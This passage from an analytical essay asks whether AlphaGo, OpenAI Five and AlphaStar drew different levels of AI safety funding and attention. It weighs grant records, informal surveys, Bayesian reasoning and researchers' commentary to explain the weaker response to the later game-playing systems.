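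The count also omits some groups. The *Timeline* records the launch of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, in 2017, and of two research groups, Ought and the Median Group, in 2018. It also suggests that Redwood Research, which McAleese's dataset dates to 2021, began on a small scale in 2019. With these corrections, about three technical groups were founded in 2016 and 2017 and five or six in 2018 and 2019. This reversed pattern isn't reliable either, because it depends on correcting the mistakes that are easiest to find, and a few changed dates can reverse the trend in a count this small.

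McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites. A search in 2025 is more likely to find groups that still exist, so it probably misses some that opened in 2018 and closed a few years later. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that the center had about 18 technical staff working on safety, compared with 10 in the dataset. A member of the Leverhulme Centre thought the dataset's figure of 25 staff there was too high, and that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Many people who work on safety at universities belong to no safety organisation, so the dataset doesn't include them.

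The dataset has only one staff number for each organisation, so it can't show how staffing changed in particular years, although McAleese describes growth of about 21% a year in technical staff, slow until around 2020 and fast afterwards, with no jump in 2016 or 2019. It lists DeepMind with a founding date of 2010 and 30 safety researchers, while AI Impacts found three or four there at the end of 2016. Most of DeepMind's growth must have come after 2016, and possibly some of it after AlphaStar.

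The *Timeline* also records what people in the field thought worth remembering. Its yearly highlights for 2016 to 2019 don't mention AlphaGo, OpenAI Five or AlphaStar. The 2016 highlights include Open Philanthropy's new priority, the Berkeley centre and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that described research questions on preventing accidents. The 2019 highlights include the launch of CSET and OpenAI's decision to hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2. So the compilers did include AI systems that started an argument about safety. However, a list of events inside the field would probably miss a donor who privately changed their mind after watching a match.

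### Size, speed and cause

Whether AI safety investment grew more after AlphaGo depends on what "more" means. In absolute terms, Open Philanthropy's grants grew more after AlphaGo than after the later results. Those grants don't show whether the same is true of the whole field, because nobody has comparable totals for 2018 and 2020.

A change in the growth rate is harder to establish because it requires a trend from before the event. For AlphaGo, there are only two yearly totals from before the Lee match, and spending almost doubled between them. Open Philanthropy's series has only one grant from before the match. The later results have more years to compare, but the totals vary too much from year to year. The straight line fitted in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* rises by $9.34 million a year, with a standard error of $4.88 million. With seven data points, the 95% confidence interval runs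 from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million. These data are too noisy to show whether giving rose over the seven years, so they can't show whether its growth sped up or slowed down in any one year.

More data from the same donor wouldn't help much, because a few large grants dominate the totals. The *Overview* found that Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, while the median was about $257,000. If a Dota 2 match had persuaded Open Philanthropy to make ten more median-sized grants in 2019, they would have added $2.6 million, less than a twentieth of the CSET grant.

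Yearly totals can't show how much growth a particular event caused, so the evidence has to come from sources such as donors' memos, interviews and researchers' accounts of changing jobs. For the first large AI grants, this evidence points to *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference and conversations with researchers, all of which had begun to change minds before AlphaGo was public. There is much less evidence about OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. No donor or founder is known to have cited either system as the reason for a grant or a new organisation. But by 2019 the main donors had already accepted that AI was a serious risk and no longer wrote long accounts of how they had come to believe it, so a small effect could easily have gone unrecorded.

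## Why might the later results have drawn a weaker response?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar probably drew less public attention than AlphaGo, but the records of grants and new organisations are too rough to show whether the two results also led to less safety investment. An explanation of the weaker attention may therefore not apply to investment. Four of the six explanations below concern how people heard about and judged the results. The other two concern what donors do, and one of those is that AlphaGo did not affect safety funding.

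### Observers expected the wins

Irpan wrote in early 2019 that AlphaStar had made less of an impression than OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot of August 2017, and he attributed the difference to surprise rather than the quality of the results. Nobody outside OpenAI knew it was working on Dota 2 until it announced that its bot had beaten a top player. DeepMind's interest in StarCraft had been public since AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

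A steady supply of news followed. According to Korzekwa's timeline, DeepMind and Blizzard announced a joint project in November 2016 and released tools for connecting programs to StarCraft II in August 2017. In March 2018 Oriol Vinyals reported progress but didn't know whether an agent could beat the best players. That November he showed videos of an agent beating the game's hardest built-in opponent. But DeepMind hid how strong AlphaStar had become. When Komincz and Wünsch visited, staff had them cover their team shirts with DeepMind hoodies so nobody would guess why they were there. Irpan expected good results from the January broadcast but was still surprised by how strong the agent was.

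After the one-on-one bot, people had reason to expect OpenAI Five. Two days after the June 2018 announcement, Irpan (2018) wrote that the result had come a bit earlier than expected, "but not by a lot", and that people were reacting more calmly than the year before. By April 2019, Irpan thought OG would have a chance against it only if the rules changed radically, because going from semi-professional to professional strength is mostly a matter of more training.

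In January and February 2019, Korzekwa informally surveyed friends, colleagues at AI Impacts and members of an effective altruism Facebook group about AlphaStar. Of the 20 who gave usable replies, eight had expected AlphaStar's level of play at around that time, seven had expected it later, one earlier, and four had no expectation. The average expected date, weighted by expertise, was nine months after the announcement.

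This evidence is weak because the respondents rated their own knowledge of StarCraft II and of AI at slightly under 5 out of 10 on average, and they answered after hearing the result, when people easily convince themselves that they saw it coming. Korzekwa also suspects that some of them had expected the win to take much longer, but changed their forecasts in 2016 when they learned that DeepMind was working on the game. Their surprise would then have come in 2016 rather than at the win.

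Information theory measures the surprise of an event as log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the observer gave it beforehand. One bit is the surprise of a single coin toss. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of beating a champion and AlphaStar an 80% chance of beating a professional. AlphaGo's win would then carry log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits of surprise, and AlphaStar's would carry log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.3 bits, about a tenth as much.

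This doesn't settle how much more worried about AI the observer should become. That depends on Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief after new evidence:

P(R | win) = P(R) × P(win | R) / P(win)

Suppose the observer starts by giving a 20% probability to R, the claim that AI will pose severe risks within 20 years. The table shows four possible wins.

| What the win is like | Chance of the win if R is true | Chance if R is false | Overall chance | Surprise | Belief in R afterwards |
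|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected and irrelevant to risk | 10% | 10% | 10% | 3.3 bits | 20% |
| Unexpected and worrying | 30% | 5% | 10% | 3.3 bits | 60% |
| Unexpected and reassuring | 2% | 12% | 10% | 3.3 bits | 4% |
| Expected and slightly worrying | 100% | 75% | 80% | 0.3 bits | 25% |

The three unexpected wins are equally surprising, but one leaves the belief in R unchanged, one triples it and one cuts it to a fifth of its starting value. The change depends on how much more likely the win is if R is true than if R is false. Surprise still limits how far the belief can rise, because P(win | R) can't exceed 1. A win with an 80% chance can't lift a 20% belief above 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%. Expectation could therefore explain a weak response to AlphaStar, but AlphaGo's surprise would have produced a strong response only among people who thought a win at Go was evidence about risk.

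The one-on-one Dota bot helps test whether surprise increased safety funding, because it was the bigger surprise for Irpan. If surprise had that effect, some new funding should have followed in late 2017 or 2018. The clearest known reaction is Musk's email about the "next step for OpenAI", which led to a search for money to build AI. Excluding its two largest grants, Open Philanthropy gave less for AI risk in 2018 than in 2017.

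OpenAI Five surprised some researchers, which is also a problem for the claim that people expected the later wins. OpenAI's own researchers had thought that games as long as Dota 2 would need fundamentally new methods. So had Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of AI safety research. In a July 2018 issue, Shah was "particularly surprised" that OpenAI had managed without them. In 2019, Shah wrote that OpenAI Five had been much better than expected, and that AlphaStar would have been too if OpenAI Five hadn't come first.

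Irpan points out that DeepMind researchers had published a paper on evaluating Go positions more than a year before the AlphaGo paper. People who followed the research closely may have been less surprised than the public by AlphaGo and more surprised by OpenAI Five. But surprise at OpenAI Five couldn't bring a researcher like Shah into AI safety, because he already worked in the field.

### Critics discounted the wins

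Irpan describes a habit that many AI researchers complain about, often called the AI effect. When a machine does something new, people quickly find a reason why it doesn't count. Some decide the task never required intelligence. Others point to something inhuman about how the machine did it, as they did with chess programs that won by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

Johan Sundstein, the captain of the OG team that lost to OpenAI Five, compared the system to hydraulics, which are stronger than muscles without being a better version of them. The Yale Herald's *Why AI Doesn’t Scare Me* quotes him saying that he doesn't believe in comparing it to human performance at all. François Chollet thought that enough training could produce skill at any one game, so he argued that "we'd have learned nothing from the outcome", whether such a system won or lost against the top players. In Bayesian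 terms, he thought a win was about equally likely whether or not machines were getting closer to general intelligence.

StarCraft made it easy to discount AlphaStar's wins. Professionals are famous for their speed, and Irpan notes that precise control of units in battle is the game's most visible skill and the most exciting for spectators. AlphaStar's inhuman play was therefore easy to notice. In Korzekwa's survey, people rated twelve possible reasons for AlphaStar's wins against Komincz, and its bursts of speed and its view of the map were rated highest.

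Some people who worried about AI risk also discounted the results. The safety researcher David Krueger was less impressed by both systems because they could do things no human can, and because neither project had produced a clear, general insight about algorithms, as AlphaZero had. Richard Ngo, who later worked on safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, suggested in *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) that Dota might be easier than people thought. A player with superb control of its hero might need to recognise only a few dozen patterns and respond well to them.

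Through self-play, OpenAI Five had found a way of switching lanes, the paths between the two bases, that human players had taken years to invent. Ngo knew that his argument had to account for this. His explanation was that OpenAI Five could carry out a complicated plan, but the training process had done the planning, much as evolution equips animals with skills they don't understand. He therefore predicted that even if the system beat professionals, members of the public would find some strange strategy that defeated it. Nine months later, a team in the Arena beat it ten times in a row.

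Ngo thought this was good news for AI safety in the short and medium term, because developers would be able to build agents that were far better than people at most tasks, even intellectually demanding ones, but still failed in unfamiliar surroundings. This resembles the reassuring win in the table. A reader could find OpenAI Five impressive, study it carefully and come away less worried. But Ngo added that once researchers worked out how to train an agent to plan, the agent might quickly become very good at planning.

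Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Korzekwa wrote that AlphaStar showed one of two things: either AI can plan ahead, balance priorities and invent tactics that work, or some tasks that seem to need those abilities don't need them much. The second possibility isn't obviously more comforting. One reader on LessWrong asked which other problems that seem to require planning a similar network might solve. Another imagined an AI shooting people in the street while commentators insisted that it was merely good at aiming and that its strategy was awful. Superhuman speed is part of the danger a machine might pose to people, even if its strategy is poor.

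There is direct evidence that criticism changed minds. One reader recalled having been "quite impressed" by AlphaStar until the post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* explained its limitations. Another disagreed with much of the post but found it and Korzekwa's study useful for judging how general current methods were. Shah was not persuaded by the complaints about fairness, and thought the two systems' superhuman actions hardly diminished what they had achieved. Shah was less interested in whether AlphaStar had quite reached the top human level than in the fact that it was anywhere close.

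The AI effect can't by itself explain the difference from AlphaGo, because by definition it applies to every achievement. The disputes over the matches are more useful for explaining it, since critics had less to object to in AlphaGo's case, where nobody could attribute a win to fast clicking. DeepMind had removed most of AlphaStar's advantages by October 2019, so if unfairness had weakened the response, the Grandmaster result should have drawn a stronger one than the January matches did. No such response is visible, although a second announcement about the same system was bound to be less exciting than the first.

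### Go had a standing that video games lacked

Go is more than 2,500 years old, and Chinese scholars once counted it among the four arts an educated person should master, along with music, calligraphy and painting. Lee Sedol was a celebrity in South Korea. If Go's cultural standing explains the strong response to AlphaGo, that response should have been strongest in East Asia.

The public record fits that well. Two days after the match ended, the South Korean government announced that it would put 1 trillion won, about $860 million, into AI research over five years. This was clearly a response to the match. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock". In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, though the timing alone doesn't show that the match caused the plan.

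South Korea's response was also different in kind, since it was paying for more capable AI rather than for safety. The main donors to AI safety lived in the United States, where few people play Go, and there is no sign that the game's history influenced them. Go's cultural standing is therefore a good explanation for AlphaGo's fame and for some governments' spending on AI, but a poor one for safety donors' decisions.

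The contrast between the games is also weaker than it looks, and the occasion and the opponent may have mattered as much as the game. In South Korea, television channels broadcast professional StarCraft matches and the best players had large followings, so StarCraft was the video game most likely to cause a second shock there. But Komincz is Polish and Wünsch is German, and DeepMind never staged a public match against a Korean champion. In Dota 2, the best-known East Asian players to face OpenAI Five in public were the Chinese stars at The International in 2018, who beat it.

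### Language models took the attention

On 14 February 2019, three weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins, OpenAI presented GPT-2. It released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, training code and data because people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk.

Safety researchers discussed this at once. MIRI (2019) quoted OpenAI's reasons in its newsletter and linked to an article in The Verge that discussed them alongside MIRI's own disclosure policies, and to commentary by three other people. MIRI had itself announced near the end of 2018 that it would keep its research private by default, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

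GPT-2 raised the practical question of when a developer should withhold a system, which the games didn't. A Dota 2 program was of little use for anything else, so nobody needed to decide whether it was too dangerous to publish. People were still discussing the question in 2024, when *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) recommended an essay by Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI in 2019, revisiting the decision about GPT-2's release. By then anyone could train a model of that class for about $20. In the passage Willison quoted, Clark wrote that a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

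Competition for attention can only explain what happened after GPT-2 appeared. By then, OpenAI Five had been public for almost eight months, and its early wins and losses in 2018 were over. AlphaStar had been public for three weeks. The explanation fits OpenAI Five's match against OG in April 2019 and AlphaStar's Grandmaster result that October much better.

It is also unclear whether GPT-2 displaced the games in safety researchers' minds. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in January 2020, links to more than 300 pieces of work. Its section on AI progress gives one sentence each to AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and GPT-2, which it calls the best known of several new language models. These entries come near the end of the review, which is mainly about how to make AI safe.

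Attention could also grow without an increase in investment. GPT-2 started a public argument about danger, but no surge of safety funding is known to have followed it in 2019, and Open Philanthropy had decided on its largest grant of the period before the model appeared. If GPT-2 did not produce a surge, the lack of one after the Dota 2 and StarCraft II results is less surprising.

### Donors followed arguments, people and plans

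A donor who funds researchers they trust for three or five years at a time has little reason to make a new grant because a program won a game. If most safety donors worked this way, their giving should change when a grant comes up for renewal, when a promising researcher or director becomes available, or when the donor's wealth changes.

The *Timeline of AI safety* records several changes in how donors made decisions during the years of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, and these changes show a field that was settling into routines. In 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools money from individual donors, began to make grants more regularly, and Open Philanthropy introduced its annual fellowships. In 2019 Open Philanthropy started using a committee drawn from the effective altruism movement to set the size of some grants, including those to MIRI. That same year, the new Survival and Flourishing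 Fund took over distributing money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Tallinn's giving rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021. The *Timeline* attributes this mainly to the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a pledge he made in 2020. Someone who knew only the totals might have looked for an impressive AI system to explain the rise.

Safety researchers' arguments didn't depend on results in games like StarCraft II either. Shah's review describes debates about whether advanced AI would pursue goals of its own, whether it would take the form of a single agent or many specialised services, and whether people would notice problems early enough to fix them.

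People who attributed OpenAI Five's success mainly to computation could have taken it as a reason for less urgency. Shah's review reports a growing view that progress in AI came largely from using more computation. Computation tends to grow steadily, while a new idea can arrive suddenly, so on this view AI was more likely to improve gradually and people would have more time to respond. The review also includes the opposing view that researchers might still need a deep new insight that no amount of computation would supply.

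Yet arguments about AI risk rest partly on assumptions about AI progress, which new evidence can change. Karnofsky mentioned Go when he explained why he thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. A donor who came to expect it sooner after the OG match might have approved a larger budget at the next renewal without writing down why. Plans and routines would delay and hide such an effect, but they wouldn't rule it out.

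### AlphaGo may not have moved safety money either

If AlphaGo had no effect on AI safety investment, there is no decline to explain. Investment was already growing before DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, and Karnofsky, in his account of how he came to take AI risk seriously, credits a book, a conference and conversations with researchers.

Even if safety donors generally ignore milestones, they might have made an exception for AlphaGo because it came early, when the field was small and few donors had settled plans. The field would then have been harder to influence by the time OpenAI Five and AlphaStar appeared. Alternatively, donors may have been open to persuasion by a game, but the later games didn't persuade them.

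This argument is weak because it relies on donors not having mentioned AlphaGo. Donors rarely record everything that influenced them, and the conversations that persuaded Karnofsky's colleagues took place while AlphaGo was in the news. A few people probably changed direction because of it, like the mathematician who took deep learning seriously after the match and joined the field years later, but an effect of that size would be far too small to see in yearly totals. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, so a lack of records crediting them doesn't prove that they had no effect.

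### People whom the later systems did move

A student's 2020 essay in the Yale Herald comes closest to the reaction one might have expected from more people. OpenAI Five and GPT-3 had both achieved remarkable results by scaling up existing algorithms. The student concluded that the field no longer had to wait for a fundamental breakthrough, and machines that could radically change society were much closer than a few decades away.

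The student, however, thought that such systems couldn't plot against anyone because they stop learning after training, and that the real threat was the people who control them. So OpenAI Five helped convince the student that powerful AI was near, but not that it called for the kind of safety work Open Philanthropy funded. The essay is also evidence against the simple explanation that language models drew attention away from the games, since the two reinforced each other in the student's thinking.

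The systems changed what people already concerned about AI worked on. AlphaStar prompted an organisation in the AI safety field to produce Korzekwa's study of the system's speed. The dispute over speed also raised wider worries among readers on LessWrong. One thought that DeepMind's chart of average actions per minute had misled people, and took this as a bad sign for how companies would report on more dangerous systems. Another feared similarly flattering comparisons in future safety tests.

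Shah found both systems worth thinking about. In the July 2018 newsletter, Shah noted that a version of OpenAI's program trained with a serious bug in the code still learned to beat people, and called this "Not encouraging for safety". If a system can succeed despite such a bug, developers can hardly rely on failure to reveal their mistakes. In the same issue, Shah also used the bug to make a more hopeful point, that a flaw in an AI system is more likely to make it somewhat worse at its task than to make it catastrophic.

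After AlphaStar, Shah wrote that training a program against copies of itself, known as self-play, may prepare it badly for working with people. A program that overestimates its opponent just wins by more, but if it misjudges a partner, both can fail. OpenAI was more optimistic. At the OG match, it showed that OpenAI Five could play on a team with humans despite having trained only with and against programs, and said the ease of this gave it hope that future systems could be very beneficial. Later in 2019, Shah and colleagues at Berkeley tested the question in a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked* and found that agents trained by self-play worked well with each other but much less well with people.

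Bill Gates and Garry Kasparov also commented on the Dota 2 project, but neither remark is known to have led to a grant. Gates called its 2018 wins a big deal because they required teamwork. Kasparov, the former chess champion, said after the bots' defeats at The International that they would get there "sooner than expected".

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true at once because they apply at different points between a match and a grant. Suppose that 1,000 people are in a position to fund AI safety or to start working on it. For AlphaGo, say that 80% of them hear about the win, half of those become more worried, and 1% of the worried ones act:

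1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 4 people

For a later result, say that 40% hear about it and a quarter of those become more worried:

1,000 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 1 person

These invented numbers illustrate how two modest differences can multiply into a large one. Go's cultural standing and the competition from GPT-2 affect how many people hear about a result. Expectations and disputes affect how many become more worried. Donors' plans affect how many act. If only one worried person in 10,000 acts, the same calculation gives 0.04 and 0.01 people, so in practice nobody acts in either case. Donors' habits can therefore mean that even AlphaGo had no effect, while the other explanations remain true of everyone who watched and did nothing.

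The main disagreement is about safety investment. Surprise, fairness or cultural standing can explain why it responded less to the later systems only if it responded to AlphaGo. Someone who denies that it did can still accept all three as explanations of the difference in press coverage.

There is a smaller tension between the explanation that people expected the later results and the explanation that they discounted them. Someone who fully expected AlphaStar to win had no need to explain the win away, whereas a win without the speed advantage would still have surprised someone who thought that advantage made the result meaningless. Both reactions were common, but probably in different people. Researchers like Irpan were more likely to have expected the result, and StarCraft players were more likely to object to how AlphaStar won. Safety donors might have belonged to either group or neither.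 Their written forecasts from before the matches and their reasons for the next round of grants would help show which.
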